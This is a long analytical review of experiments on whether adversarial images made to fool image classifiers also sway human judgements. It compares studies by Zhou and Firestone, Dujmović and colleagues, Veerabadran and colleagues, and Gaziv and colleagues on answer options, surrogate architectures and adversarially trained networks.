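The table compares the percentage of people who Zhou and Firestone reported agreed with the machine labels more often than chance with the average percentage agreement that Dujmović and colleagues calculated from the same data.

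| Task | People above chance | Average agreement | Agreement by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, random alternative | 98 | 74 | 50 |
| Fooling images, network's second choice | 91 | 62 | 50 |
| Fooling images, 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88 | 10 | 2 |
| Fooling images, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90 | 10 | 2 |
| Static patterns, eight pictures | 81 | 29 | 12.5 |
| Altered digits, nine options | 89 | 16 | 11 |
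| Photographs with a perturbed corner | 87 | 73 | 50 |
| Rendered objects | 83 | 60 | 50 |

*An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, a blog post from April 2019, tested whether each participant did significantly better than guessing. Only 31 per cent did when the alternative was the network's second choice, and only 8 per cent did for the static patterns. These tests are hard to pass because each person gave few answers. For example, a participant had to match at least four of the eight static patterns. Still, "91 per cent of people" can describe a group in which most members' answers are hard to tell from guesses.

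Pooling people's answers can also hide disagreement, because the most popular answer can match the machine's even when most people answered differently. For three quarters of the static patterns, the most popular human answer was also the machine's. Zhou and Firestone suggested that if each participant counted as a vote, the crowd might look as confident as a network. But on average, 29 per cent of answers to these patterns matched the machine's.

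Agreement also varied widely between images. In an early version of the critique, *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2019) showed people ten regular patterns with ten answer options. Agreement ranged from 5 to 59 per cent depending on the picture, although the network was over 99 per cent confident about every one. In Zhou and Firestone's data for 48 labels, agreement was at or below chance for 21 images. At the other extreme, the pattern for "chainlink fence" looks like a chainlink fence. Still, the labels were not arbitrary to people, even where few chose them. When Dujmović and colleagues ranked people's answers by popularity, the machine's label came ninth or tenth on average, whereas random answers would put it around 24th.

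Firestone reviewed the critique for the journal *eLife*, which published the exchange. He argued that he and Zhou had only set out to show that the images were not totally unrecognisable. He compared their study to a test of a diet that somebody has called totally ineffective. If 95 per cent of dieters lose some weight, the claim is false, however little each of them loses. Dujmović and colleagues replied that the 2015 paper had claimed only that unrecognisable images can be produced, not that every image is unrecognisable. They also pointed out that Zhou and Firestone had written of "surprisingly universal agreement". The two sides hardly differ on the numbers. Agreement was above chance in every experiment, but it was low when people had many options.

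### How answer options inflate agreement

Agreement with the machine averaged 74 per cent when the alternative was a random label, but was 10 per cent when people chose among 48 labels, although the pictures were the same. A hypothetical example shows how much the labels offered can affect agreement. Suppose a picture has one visible feature, such as an orange curve, that fits a tenth of all labels, including the machine's, and that people choose at random among the labels that fit. If they choose between the machine's label and a random one, the random label fits only a tenth of the time, so they agree with the machine on 95 per cent of trials. If they choose from the network's full list of 1,000 labels, 100 labels fit, so they agree with the machine on 1 per cent of trials.

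Dujmović and colleagues tested agreement using ten of the original patterns and four answer options. In one condition, the other three options were random labels, and people agreed with the network 49.8 per cent of the time. In the other, they were labels that shared a visible feature with the picture, and agreement fell to 28.5 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. For example, the network labelled a pattern containing a fluorescent orange curve "volcano" with over 99 per cent confidence. The other options people saw in the second condition were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which had also been available to the network.

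Zhou and Firestone had tried to rule out this explanation by offering the network's second-ranked label as the alternative. They took the remaining agreement as a sign that people notice more than superficial features. But when a network gives its top label a probability of 99 per cent, the probabilities of the other labels differ very little, so the second-ranked label may not be the one people find most tempting.

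In his review, Firestone objected that the harder options came close to "double-dipping", because the experimenters picked labels that seemed to them to fit and other people, who see much as they do, then agreed. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledged this risk and that their result does not prove that agreement would be near chance with all 1,000 labels. Their experiment shows that "volcano" is not clearly the best label for people, though the pattern does share features with a volcano, such as an orange curve.

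Forced choice can also detect partial understanding that free description misses. *Can you hear me now?* (Lepori and Firestone, 2020) studied distorted voice commands that speech-recognition software recognises but that listeners in earlier research could not write down. Given two clips, people could tell which one contained speech, and in another experiment they solved simple sums posed in the distorted speech. However, the incorrect clip in the first task was the correct clip played backwards, so the two had the same length, loudness and pitch range. With images, a random alternative label may name an object of a different colour or shape, so people can reject it for reasons that have little to do with the network's choice.

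### How the choice of images changes the result

The evolutionary algorithm had produced five patterns for each category. Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people to pick the patterns most and least like the category, then tested both patterns on 200 other people, using random answer options. People agreed with the network's label far more often than chance for the most typical patterns and significantly less often than chance for the least typical ones, though the network was equally confident about both. For "tile roof", replacing one pattern with another reduced agreement from 75 to about 17 per cent.

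Firestone replied that anyone who searches for undecipherable images will find some, as he and Zhou had predicted. He and Zhou had used the images printed in the 2015 paper rather than selecting their own. This protects them from a charge of bias, although the images in a published figure are not necessarily a random sample either. Dujmović and colleagues answered that they wanted to know whether people and networks share an idea of what a tile roof looks like. If so, people's answers should not depend much on which of the network's "tile roof" images they see.

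Agreement also depended on the training data and the algorithm. With ten answer options, it averaged 26 per cent for patterns made to fool networks trained on ImageNet. For patterns made to fool a network trained on handwritten digits, it was 13.5 per cent for regular patterns and 10.4 per cent for static. Even the regular patterns' small excess over the 10 per cent expected by chance may come from people's habit of answering "0" or "1" when they saw nothing.

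In a further experiment, Dujmović and colleagues made new images resembling static with a gradient-based attack, which is closer to the methods other studies have used on people. They started from random pixels and changed them until AlexNet or ResNet-18 classified the image as the target with over 99 per cent confidence. Participants were asked which of three such images contained, for example, a robin. They did no better than chance, either overall or on any single image.

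Firestone considered this the most interesting experiment in the paper and suggested that people's eyes might fail to pick up the relevant detail. He cited the attack through a retinal layer, whose images look meaningful to people. But nobody has shown that the layer makes them look meaningful.

A bigger problem for the experiment is that each image was made to fool only one network, and even other networks rarely give such images the target label. The reviewers asked how well ResNet-18 would recognise the images made for AlexNet. If it also failed, people's failure would not indicate a special gap between humans and machines. Dujmović and colleagues responded with a new experiment on different images, so the question about the static images remains open.

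### Predicting a mistake and making it

People can predict a machine's label for an image without perceiving the image that way themselves. The experiment with altered digits shows this most clearly. Participants had to name a digit other than the original, so a person who saw an obvious 4 might reason that a stray line could make a machine classify it as a 9. As the 2019 blog post points out, this is evidence that people can work out what misleads a network, not that they process images as it does. The post also found that the most common answer by far was "8", whatever the network's label.

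The "What is this?" experiment did not ask people to guess at a machine's reasoning, yet their average agreement with the machine labels was 10.0 per cent, compared with 10.1 per cent when they had to guess. Zhou and Firestone took this to mean that agreement did not depend on the guessing task. It could equally mean that people told to think like a machine ignored the instruction and named whatever the pattern resembled. These patterns contained no real object for people to misidentify. Nobody repeated the experiment with the altered photographs, where people would presumably have named the real object, such as a daisy.

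Zhou and Firestone doubted that people recognised most of the images in the ordinary sense. They distinguished looking like something from looking to *be* that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone believing that it is one. A network's output can't show this difference, because it always distributes confidence over a fixed list of labels. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, used this distinction to defend giving people the same restricted list. He argued that a person can be confident that "crossword puzzle" is the best available label for a pattern without thinking that it is one, and that the network's confidence may amount to much the same thing.

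This makes the network's answers less bizarre, but it also limits what agreement can prove. If people only judge which label fits best, a match with the machine shows that the picture contains something resembling the target, but not that they misperceive the picture.

### Whether transfer between machines predicts transfer to people

Zhou and Firestone's "knowable noise" conjecture is that an attack's images will tend to resemble their target to people if the attack produces visible noise, transfers robustly, and works on a system that recognises objects as accurately as people do. Firestone later suggested more generally that people may be more sensitive to attacks that fool more systems. If this is right, researchers could choose surrogate models by testing perturbations on other networks, with much less need for human participants.

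The photographs with a perturbed corner fit one part of the conjecture, that visible noise is often meaningful. People preferred the machine's label for all 22 of them, and the perturbed corner sometimes contained what looked like a miniature of the target, such as a small milk can. But these images came from an attack on one network, so they don't test the part about transfer.

Dujmović and colleagues tested that part more directly. From 10,000 evolved patterns, they took 20 that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way, with a median confidence of 93 per cent. When the alternatives were random, people chose the networks' label much more often than the 25 per cent expected by chance. When the alternatives shared visible features with the picture, people chose it slightly less often than chance. These results closely resembled those for the earlier patterns, which nobody had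 selected for transfer. People also agreed with one another more than with the networks, which suggests that they were not answering at random but usually saw something other than what the networks' label named.

Two steps in the selection made agreement less likely, however. The researchers based the competing labels on what 20 other people had said the patterns looked like, so participants who agreed with the networks had to choose their label over the most natural human descriptions. The first author also removed any pattern that looked like a real example of its category. This makes sense for a study of truly adversarial images, but it excludes patterns that fooled many networks and also convinced people, so the experiment could not have shown whether such patterns were common among the 10,000.

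The 20 patterns therefore show that nearly all of ten networks can give an image its target label even when it doesn't look mainly like the target to people, but they don't show how often this happens. They also don't show what happens when an attacker optimises one image on many networks at once, because these patterns were selected for transfer only after the algorithm had made them. All ten networks were trained on ImageNet, so their agreement may partly reflect what they learned from the same photographs. Someone choosing a surrogate model can at best use success on held-out networks to discard perturbations that are unlikely to work on people. It cannot replace a test on people, which needs wrong answer choices that fit the picture about as well as the target does.

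## Small perturbations seen without a time limit, and convolution against self-attention

People's agreement with machine labels can look strong simply because the other labels fit the picture badly. Veerabadran and colleagues avoided this problem by having people compare two versions of one photograph instead of choosing between two labels. The perturbations changed each pixel value by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels, and people had no time limit. In three such experiments, people's choices matched the networks' outputs slightly more often than chance. A fourth experiment compared perturbations from convolutional networks with those from self-attention networks.

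### Why the photograph drops out

A clear photograph of an omelette looks so little like a cat that a faint perturbation has almost no chance of making anyone call it one. Suppose the evidence for "cat" in a picture is a sum $s(x) + d(\delta)$, where the photograph contributes $s(x)$ and the perturbation contributes $d(\delta)$. Someone naming a single picture will answer "omelette" whatever the perturbation adds, because $s(x)$ is so low. Someone comparing two versions of the photograph judges only the difference:

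$$[s(x)+d(\delta_1)] - [s(x)+d(\delta_2)] = d(\delta_1) - d(\delta_2)$$

The photograph's contribution cancels, so even a tiny $d$ can determine the choice. Real perception is probably not additive, though, since the same pattern may look like an ear on one photograph and like nothing on another.

The researchers computed the perturbations jointly on six accurate ImageNet networks and recruited about 100 people online for each target category or pair of categories. Each person judged 96 image pairs, not counting attention checks. The instructions asked people to use their own perceptual judgement, but also told them that their answers would be compared with a machine's. This might have tempted some of them to guess the machine's answer, as Zhou and Firestone's participants had to, but they had little to base such a guess on. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*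 (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) reports that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily.

### Sharpness, distortion and a strange question

In Experiment 2, the photograph already showed the target category (cat, dog, bird or bottle). The researchers perturbed one version towards that category and the other away from it. "Which image looks more cat-like?" is a natural question about two pictures of a cat, but the perturbations might simply have sharpened one and blurred the other. People may find a sharper cat more cat-like without responding to anything specific to cats.

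Experiment 3 used photographs from other categories, such as an omelette perturbed towards "cat", and paired each with a version carrying the same perturbation flipped left to right. Making an omelette look sharper would not obviously make it look more like a cat. The left-right flip is a stricter control than the upside-down flip in the 2018 experiment, because the left and right halves of a photograph tend to resemble each other, so the flipped perturbation may keep some of its effect.

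However, two perturbations of equal size may not be equally visible on a photograph. People might have picked the version that looked more distorted because an omelette that resembles a cat ought to look odd. A control experiment showed that the unflipped versions did look more distorted, but Veerabadran and colleagues found that distortion did not account for people's choices.

Experiment 4 dealt with this problem through its design. The researchers perturbed the two versions towards two different wrong categories, such as cat and truck, and alternated between blocks of trials that asked for the more cat-like picture and blocks that asked for the more truck-like one. Suppose a person prefers distorted pictures, or has any other preference that ignores the question, and therefore picks the cat version with probability $q$ every time. That person agrees with the networks at a rate of $q$ on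 the cat question and $1-q$ on the truck question, so the average is

$$\frac{q + (1-q)}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

Only people whose choices change with the question can average more than 50 per cent. The drawback is that asking which of two omelettes looks more cat-like makes little sense, and people may interpret the question differently.

The choice of categories also limits the test, because all four pairs set an animal against a manufactured object (sheep and chair, dog and bottle, cat and truck, and elephant and clock). Participants might have needed only a hint of fur or curved outlines in one version and of straight edges in the other, rather than anything specific to cats. Perturbations towards two similar animals would be a harder test.

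The table gives the results, averaged over the four budgets. The last column is the correlation, across images, between people's bias and a held-out network's bias.

| Experiment | Two versions of the photograph | People | Choices in the predicted direction, 95% confidence interval (%) | Correlation with held-out network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Towards and away from its own category | 389 | 53–55 | 0.13 |
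| 3 | Towards a wrong category, and the same perturbation flipped | 396 | 55–57 | 0.29 |
| 4 | Towards two different wrong categories | 389 | 55–57 | 0.18 |

The bias was above chance for every category or pair of categories in all three experiments, though its size varied between them. Veerabadran and colleagues found no sign that a few unusual images produced the result of Experiment 4. They also found no evidence that people responded more to conspicuous perturbations, such as texture painted into a plain sky, than to inconspicuous ones. People made few errors when naming the object in a single perturbed picture, even at 16 levels.

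### How small the effect was

The bias grew with the budget in all three experiments, and in Experiments 3 and 4 it grew faster for some categories than for others. It was still detectable at a budget of 2 levels, one-sixteenth of the budget used in the 2018 experiment. For pictures of 256 × 256 pixels, a 2-level budget allows an $\ell_2$ length of at most about 3.5, far below the 30 or so that people tolerate in random perturbations.

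With perturbations of 2 levels in Experiment 4, people chose the picture that the networks favoured on 52 per cent of trials, where chance was 50 per cent. A held-out network given the same kind of choice did so on 85.3 per cent.

Inattention cannot account for much of this gap. If people were as sensitive as the held-out network but guessed blindly on a fraction $\lambda$ of trials, their rate would be

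$$0.853\,(1-\lambda) + 0.5\,\lambda = 0.52$$

which gives $\lambda \approx 0.94$. They would have had to guess on 94 per cent of trials, and only about one such participant in twenty would have passed the attention checks. Veerabadran and colleagues also regard inattention as a minor factor. They put more weight on differences between people and networks, including the richer visual experience people learn from and the many feedback connections in the visual cortex.

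The correlations with the held-out network are harder to interpret. Squaring them suggests that the network's bias accounts for between 2 and 8 per cent of the variation in how strongly different images affected people. Noise in the human data partly explains these low percentages. Each correlation covers 1,536 images with roughly 24 answers per image, so few that chance alone moves an image's score by about 10 percentage points, more than the average effect. The true relationship could therefore be considerably stronger than the correlations suggest.

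The images, however, appear to include all four budgets, and a larger budget increases the bias of both people and networks. Some of the correlation may therefore come from differences in budget, and that part would disappear among images with the same budget. The correlations show that the held-out network helps predict which images bias people, but it would be poor at picking out individual images that do.

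### Two surrogates of equal accuracy

Veerabadran and colleagues then asked whether the kind of network matters. They built one surrogate from two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ResNet-200, and another from two self-attention networks, the vision transformers ViT-L16 and ViT-B32. All four were pretrained on the same 300 million photographs from Google's internal JFT collection, then trained on ImageNet. The two surrogates were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, at 86.3 per cent for the convolutional pair and 86.6 per cent for the self-attention pair.

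A version of Experiment 4 tested the two surrogates separately. The convolutional perturbations moved people's choices in the predicted direction 51.5 per cent of the time, and the self-attention perturbations 52.5 per cent. Both figures were reliably above chance, but the difference between them was not statistically significant (p = 0.062).

These effects were also smaller than the 5 to 7 points that the six-network ensemble produced in Experiment 4. This difference fits the evidence that attacking more networks at once improves transfer. But the ensembles also differed in which networks they contained, so the number of networks may not be the reason.

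In Experiment 5, the researchers perturbed each photograph towards the same wrong category twice, once with the convolutional surrogate and once with the self-attention surrogate, at a budget of 16 levels. They showed 396 people the two versions side by side and asked which looked more like a cat, dog, bird or bottle. People chose the self-attention version 60 to 63 per cent of the time. The effect was large (Cohen's $d$ = 0.91), with the average preference almost one standard deviation from indifference.

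### Why the two comparisons disagree

A direct comparison can reveal a difference that separate tests miss, because both pictures share the same photograph and the same participant. But this sensitivity does not explain the size of the preference. Near 50 per cent, small differences in evidence translate almost proportionally into percentage points. If the self-attention perturbation adds 2.5 points of cat-likeness and the convolutional one adds 1.5, people should choose the self-attention version about 51 per cent of the time. The observed preference was at least ten times as far from chance as this predicts.

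Experiment 5 used only the largest budget, which may have widened the gap, but probably not tenfold. A better explanation is that the two tests measure different things. In the separate tests, both pictures in a pair came from the same surrogate. If self-attention perturbations are more visible, or more attractive in some general way, both pictures had that advantage and it cancelled out, whereas in Experiment 5 only one picture had it. Both pictures in Experiment 5 were also perturbed towards the same category, so the question never reversed. Someone who always picked the version with more visible structure would score 50 per cent in the separate tests and 100 per cent in Experiment 5.

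Veerabadran and colleagues found no evidence that the two sets of pictures differed in their distributions of brightness or contrast. This rules out the simplest visual differences, but not differences in how the perturbations are arranged. A useful control would be to show the same pairs and ask about an unrelated category, such as which of two cat-perturbed pictures looks more like a bottle. If people still chose the self-attention version, their preference for it would have little to do with whether it looked like a cat.

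The separate tests are therefore the fairer measure of how well each surrogate's images push people towards a chosen category. In those tests, the surrogates differed by about one percentage point, which could be chance.

### Shape bias as an explanation

Veerabadran and colleagues favour a more interesting reading of Experiment 5, in which self-attention networks represent images more as people do. Their main evidence is shape bias. The test uses pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a keyboard with the texture of an elephant. If a network labels $n_s$ pictures by their shape and $n_t$ by their texture, then

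$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

People mostly go by shape. The self-attention surrogate chose shape 46.9 per cent of the time and the convolutional one 41.7 per cent, so both chose texture more often. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2023) cites a score of 87 per cent for a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters and treats such scores as comparable to human ones. The 5.2-point gap between the surrogates is small compared with the more than 40 points that separate each of them from that score.

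*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines weaknesses in the score itself. The score is a ratio, so a network that recognises 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80 and 20 per cent. A network can also raise its score by getting worse at texture without getting better at shape.

The pictures in the standard version of the test are often unclear too. With all their labels available, ordinary convolutional networks gave the shape label for only 4 per cent of the pictures and the texture label for 21 per cent, and the score ignores the rest. On this evidence, a 5-point difference does not establish that one surrogate is better at recognising shapes.

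*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) directly measured how well networks recognise overall shape. Each pair of test pictures used the same 16 square patches, arranged to show, for example, a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other. A network got credit only if it recognised both, which it could not do from the patches alone. Of two networks with the same ViT-B/16 design and nearly equal ImageNet accuracy, the one trained on labelled photographs scored 24 per cent and the one trained on images paired with text scored 78 per cent. Both use self-attention, so self-attention does not guarantee that a network recognises overall shape well.

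Shape may still matter for transfer to people. Adversarial training raises the shape-bias score, and perturbations from adversarially trained surrogates affect people much more strongly. But Doshi and colleagues found that it left their own shape score unchanged, and *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) places an adversarially trained network well below the human range of shape bias. If shape explains the stronger effect, these tests have not yet isolated which aspect of shape is responsible.

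### Edges and coarse patterns

The researchers also noticed that the self-attention perturbations seemed to follow edges in the photographs. To measure this, they smoothed each perturbation with a filter that removes noise but keeps strong edges, then counted the edge elements that a standard edge detector found. Self-attention perturbations contained significantly more of them. The more edges the self-attention perturbation had compared with its convolutional counterpart, the more often people preferred it, though the correlation was weak (0.16 across about 415 pairs).

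This is better evidence than the shape-bias scores because it comes from the pictures that people saw. But a correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation between pairs, and noise is less likely to explain the weak result here because each pair received about 90 answers. The count also includes edges of every kind, so it does not measure whether they line up with edges in the photograph, as the researchers thought they did, or whether they resemble part of a cat. Perturbations with more edges may also be easier to notice, and Experiment 5 did not control for visibility.

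A rival explanation is that the perturbations from self-attention models were coarser. People see coarse patterns across much more of the visual field than fine ones, so a coarser perturbation has a better chance of affecting them. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) filtered fine detail out of adversarial images step by step. They found that attacks on convolutional networks depended mostly on medium and fine detail, while attacks on vision transformers worked through coarse and medium patterns. If the same holds for the pictures in Experiment 5, people may have preferred the self-attention versions because they could see more of the perturbation.

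Yet *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) suggests the opposite. It compared networks from the same families as those in Experiment 5 and found that perturbations for the vision transformer spread across almost the whole range from coarse to fine, whereas those for the convolutional networks were concentrated in coarse patterns. The two papers used different attacks and measured different things, and Chen and colleagues also worked with much smaller images, so neither result settles what people saw in Experiment 5. It would be more informative to measure the coarseness of the Experiment 5 perturbations directly and check whether it predicts people's choices better than the edge count does.

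### Other evidence on architecture

Other comparisons of the two kinds of network with people do not consistently favour self-attention. In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) attacked 127 convolutional networks and 123 vision transformers on 1,000 photographs. They looked for the smallest perturbation that changed each network's answer, then compared its location with maps of the parts people consider important for recognising the object, such as an animal's face. The vision transformers withstood larger perturbations, but the attacks on convolutional networks matched the human maps much better.

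The maps show only where a perturbation falls, so this result does not necessarily contradict Experiment 5, though it seems to. Noise on a cat's face can match the map perfectly without looking like a dog. Linsley and colleagues also did not show the perturbed pictures to people. Their result does suggest that any advantage self-attention had in Experiment 5 came from what the perturbations looked like, not from falling in the places that matter most to people.

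In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make pictures that two networks labelled differently with high confidence, then asked 60 people which label fitted better. They used four adversarially trained networks, two convolutional and two with self-attention. On pictures designed to split two other networks, the convolutional networks' preferences matched people's more closely than the self-attention networks' did, once the comparison took confidence into account. The researchers don't attribute this to architecture, because the networks' training also differed.

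Even the match between self-attention networks and human errors, which Veerabadran and colleagues cite to support their reading, depends on the measure. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021), one of the studies they rely on, found that a vision transformer had a higher shape bias than a ResNet, but that the ResNet's errors were distributed more like human errors overall. The shape-bias score counts only pictures that a network labels correctly by either shape or texture, so it misses most of the ways a network can be wrong.

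A direct test also failed to show that edges help a self-attention network. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) used attacks that destroyed the texture of pictures but left many of their edges intact. A vision transformer, being more sensitive to shape, was expected to recognise more of these pictures than a second convolutional network, but it recognised fewer of those made with convolutional networks.

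### Whether shared image statistics explain the effect

Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the effect to higher-order statistics of natural images, to which both people and networks are sensitive. These statistics describe patterns in the way many pixels vary together, unlike simple properties such as average brightness. They argue that structural similarities between networks and the visual cortex cannot be the main cause, because perturbations from both kinds of network influence people.

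The negative part of this argument is partly right. Self-attention networks lack the local filters that make convolutional networks resemble the visual cortex, yet their perturbations worked at least as well, so those filters are not necessary. But a more brain-like architecture might still help. Both surrogates lack feedback connections, and Veerabadran and colleagues list this among the likely reasons people respond so much more weakly than networks. If they are right, architecture affects how well perturbations transfer, and a surrogate with feedback might do better than either of theirs.

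The positive part is plausible but untested, because none of the experiments varied the image statistics that the networks learned. Both surrogates learned from the same photographs with the same labels, so their common effect on people could come from the photographs, the labels, the task of classifying objects or some combination. The explanation also risks restating the finding, because any pattern that shifts both people and networks is by definition one to which both are sensitive. It would explain the finding if someone specified the relevant statistics and used them to predict which new perturbations would affect people.

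Comparing the surrogates cannot separate the candidate causes either. The self-attention surrogate differed from the convolutional one in its basic operation, its shape bias, its resistance to image noise and the number of edges in its perturbations. Its two networks also divided the image into patches of different sizes, so they may have complemented each other better than two ResNets that differed mainly in depth. With only one surrogate of each kind, any of these differences could explain people's preference equally well.

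Training can change several of them without changing the architecture. Vishniakov and colleagues compared a vision transformer with ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network of similar size and accuracy. They chose ConvNeXt because older ResNets usually had less advanced training. The vision transformer still had the higher shape bias, but training on images with captions raised shape bias by 7 points for one design and 12 for the other, leaving only a marginal gap between them. Both increases were larger than the 5.2-point difference between the surrogates in Experiment 5. Linsley and colleagues trained networks of several designs to rely on the parts of pictures that people find important. Attacks on these networks then matched human maps of those parts better than attacks on any ordinary network in the sample.

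To isolate the cause, an experiment would therefore need several networks of each architecture, trained so that shape bias varied independently of architecture. Participants would judge the networks' perturbations at equal budgets in the format of Experiment 4, where a general preference for one style of perturbation cannot influence the result.

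## Adversarially trained surrogates

The surrogates in earlier experiments differed in several respects at once, which made it hard to tell which difference mattered. Gaziv and colleagues controlled for architecture and training data by computing perturbations on four ResNet-50 convolutional networks, all trained on ImageNet. One was a standard model, and the other three were adversarially trained at $\ell_2$ budgets of 1, 3 and 10. Perturbations from the standard model had almost no effect on people, while equally large ones from the network trained at a budget of 3 moved most answers to a wrong category that the researchers had chosen in advance. Each perturbation came from a single network with no retinal layer in front of it, so a large effect on people does not require an ensemble or a model of the eye.

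### A nine-way choice after a glance

The researchers recruited 119 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and had them sort pictures into dogs, cats, frogs, turtles, birds, primates, fish, crabs and insects. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds at the centre of gaze, followed by a blank screen for 200 milliseconds and then the answer buttons. The picture was about 6 degrees across, so nearly all of it fell where the eye resolves fine detail, and a retinal layer would have had little to blur.

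A session had 130 trials, of which 100 showed pictures from the main experiment. The other 30 showed unaltered photographs or the blue shapes used to measure lapses of attention. Participants generally got error feedback only on unaltered photographs, so the feedback could not teach them how to answer the perturbed ones.

The supplement to the conference version of the paper, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, reports an average lapse rate of only 4.9 per cent and a median of zero, so the lapse correction contributes little to the large effects. The supplement also supports using 30 as a reference length, since people misclassified 11.6 per cent of unaltered photographs and 13.4 per cent of photographs with random perturbations of that length, a difference well within the margin of error.

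### Driving people away from the right answer

With untargeted perturbations of length 30 from the network trained at 3, about 90 per cent of people's answers no longer named the original category. The standard model's perturbations, made from the same photographs with the same budget, hardly raised the error rate.

The 90 per cent figure establishes that the surrogate found directions in which human recognition is fragile, but it doesn't distinguish between perturbations that turn a dog into a convincing frog and those that turn it into an unrecognisable smear. Someone who could make out nothing and guessed among nine buttons would miss the original category 8 times in 9, or 89 per cent of the time.

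The perturbation had to be about twice as large for people to reach the same error rate as a held-out robust network. Gaziv and colleagues take this as a remaining mismatch between robust networks and people. But the held-out network had the same design and adversarial training as the surrogate and differed only in its random seed, so the two were about as alike as two vision systems can be. A robust network with another design might also have required a larger perturbation, in which case some of the factor of two would reflect ordinary differences between vision systems. The experiment used only ResNet-50 networks, so it can't show how much of the gap is specific to people.

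Even between such nearly identical models, the standard model's perturbations lost more of their effect than the robust models' did. Much of what changes a standard network's output is apparently specific to one training run.

The researchers also varied the viewing time for a subset of the untargeted pictures, at a perturbation length of 20. The error rate stayed about the same from 100 to 800 milliseconds, and showing the pictures for as little as 17 milliseconds raised it modestly or not at all. By contrast, Elsayed described the effect of the 2018 ensemble perturbations as mostly vanishing when people had a long time to look. Although 800 milliseconds is short of unlimited inspection, it allows about three glances at 200 to 250 milliseconds each, and looking again didn't help participants.

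### Steering people to a chosen category

The targeted perturbations show that the pictures had not simply become unreadable. At length 30, people chose the category that the researchers had picked about 60 per cent of the time, whereas guessing would give 11 per cent. The rate for unaltered photographs was even lower, because people made errors only 11.6 per cent of the time and those errors were spread over eight wrong categories, an average of about 1.5 per cent each. Perturbations from the standard model had no targeted effect.

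As a further comparison, Gaziv and colleagues blended a random photograph of the target category into the original and scaled the change down to the budget. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, so a budget of 30 covers less than a quarter of the distance, and the target is only faintly visible. People's choices stayed at baseline for all budgets up to 30. The robust surrogate therefore used the budget much more efficiently than blending did. Presumably it changed the parts that distinguish one animal from another and reused whatever the original photograph already contained.

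The 16-level limit that Veerabadran and colleagues used allows a length of at most about 28, which is nearly the same budget. Their ensemble of six standard networks shifted people's choices by about 6 percentage points on average over budgets up to that size, in a task designed to detect much weaker effects. The tasks are too different to calculate an exact ratio between the effects, but no plausible conversion would make the effects equal.

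The success rate depended only moderately on the starting picture:

| Starting picture | Answers naming the target (%) |
|---|---|
| Photographs from the networks' own dataset | 60 |
| Photographs of the same nine categories from elsewhere | 51 |
| Arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media | 55 |
| Random noise | 70 |

Noise may have given the highest rate because it contains no object to compete with the target. A participant who sees a hint of a crab in noise has no better answer to give. Gaziv and colleagues add that, for some categories, the images that started from noise often looked unconvincing, so forced choice accounts for part of the 70 per cent.

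Nor did the target have to be one of the nine categories. For a new set of animals, including koalas, octopuses and zebras, the researchers collected 60 photographs of each and averaged the features $h$ that the robust network computed for them. They then searched for the perturbation that brought the picture's own features closest to that average:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \Big\| h(x+\delta) - \frac{1}{60}\sum_{i=1}^{60} h(x_i) \Big\|^2$$

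People's answers again concentrated on the target, though less strongly on average than in the main experiment. The search never used a category score, so much of the perturbations' effect on people must come from the network's internal features.

The researchers also targeted two categories at once, such as frog and bird, aiming to split people's answers evenly between them. The split was often visible, though imperfect. Adding a third category made the task much harder within the same budget.

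Based on the 90 and 60 per cent figures, Gaziv and colleagues suggest that small changes can make most photographs look like some other category, but not like every other category. The first claim assumes that the untargeted pictures looked like another category rather than like nothing in particular, which the 90 per cent figure can't confirm. The second follows only if the surrogate finds such changes where they exist, and Gaziv and colleagues stress that it may miss some.

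### How much adversarial training is best

Training against larger perturbations did not always make a network a better surrogate. At a given budget, perturbations from the network trained at 3 disrupted people's answers most. Those from the network trained at 10 were somewhat weaker, and those from the network trained at 1 were also weaker. For targeted perturbations, Gaziv and colleagues ranked the surrogates by the smallest budget at which people chose the target with a probability above 10 per cent. The network trained at 3 came first, followed closely by the one trained at 10, then image blending, the network trained at 1 and the standard model. This ranking is more reliable than the scores behind it, because the paper gives scores of 47 for blending and 196 for the network trained at 1 but says that it searched only budgets from 0 to 30, and it does not explain the discrepancy.

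A second experiment ranked the same network first. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) used surrogates for the opposite purpose, perturbing photographs of animals so that people would recognise them more easily. With perturbations of length 20, the network trained at 3 helped people more than those trained at 1 or 10, and the standard model barely helped. The task and the participants were new, but the four networks were the ones Gaziv and colleagues had used, and two researchers worked on both papers. The agreement makes it unlikely that the ranking was an accident of one group of participants. It is weaker evidence about training levels in general, because each level had only one network, and the best level could lie anywhere between 1 and 10.

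Talbot and colleagues also tested two other surrogates. The first was a ResNet-50 trained with CutMix, a method that pastes patches of training photographs into one another and makes a network slightly harder to attack. Its perturbations gave people no significant help. The second was XCiT, an adversarially trained self-attention network, and its perturbations helped about as much as those of the robust ResNet-50. XCiT's raw perturbations showed a grid where the network cuts the picture into patches, so the researchers suppressed it by averaging the gradient over ten randomly altered copies of the picture. In this comparison, whether a surrogate worked on people depended on adversarial training, and the choice between convolution and self-attention made little difference.

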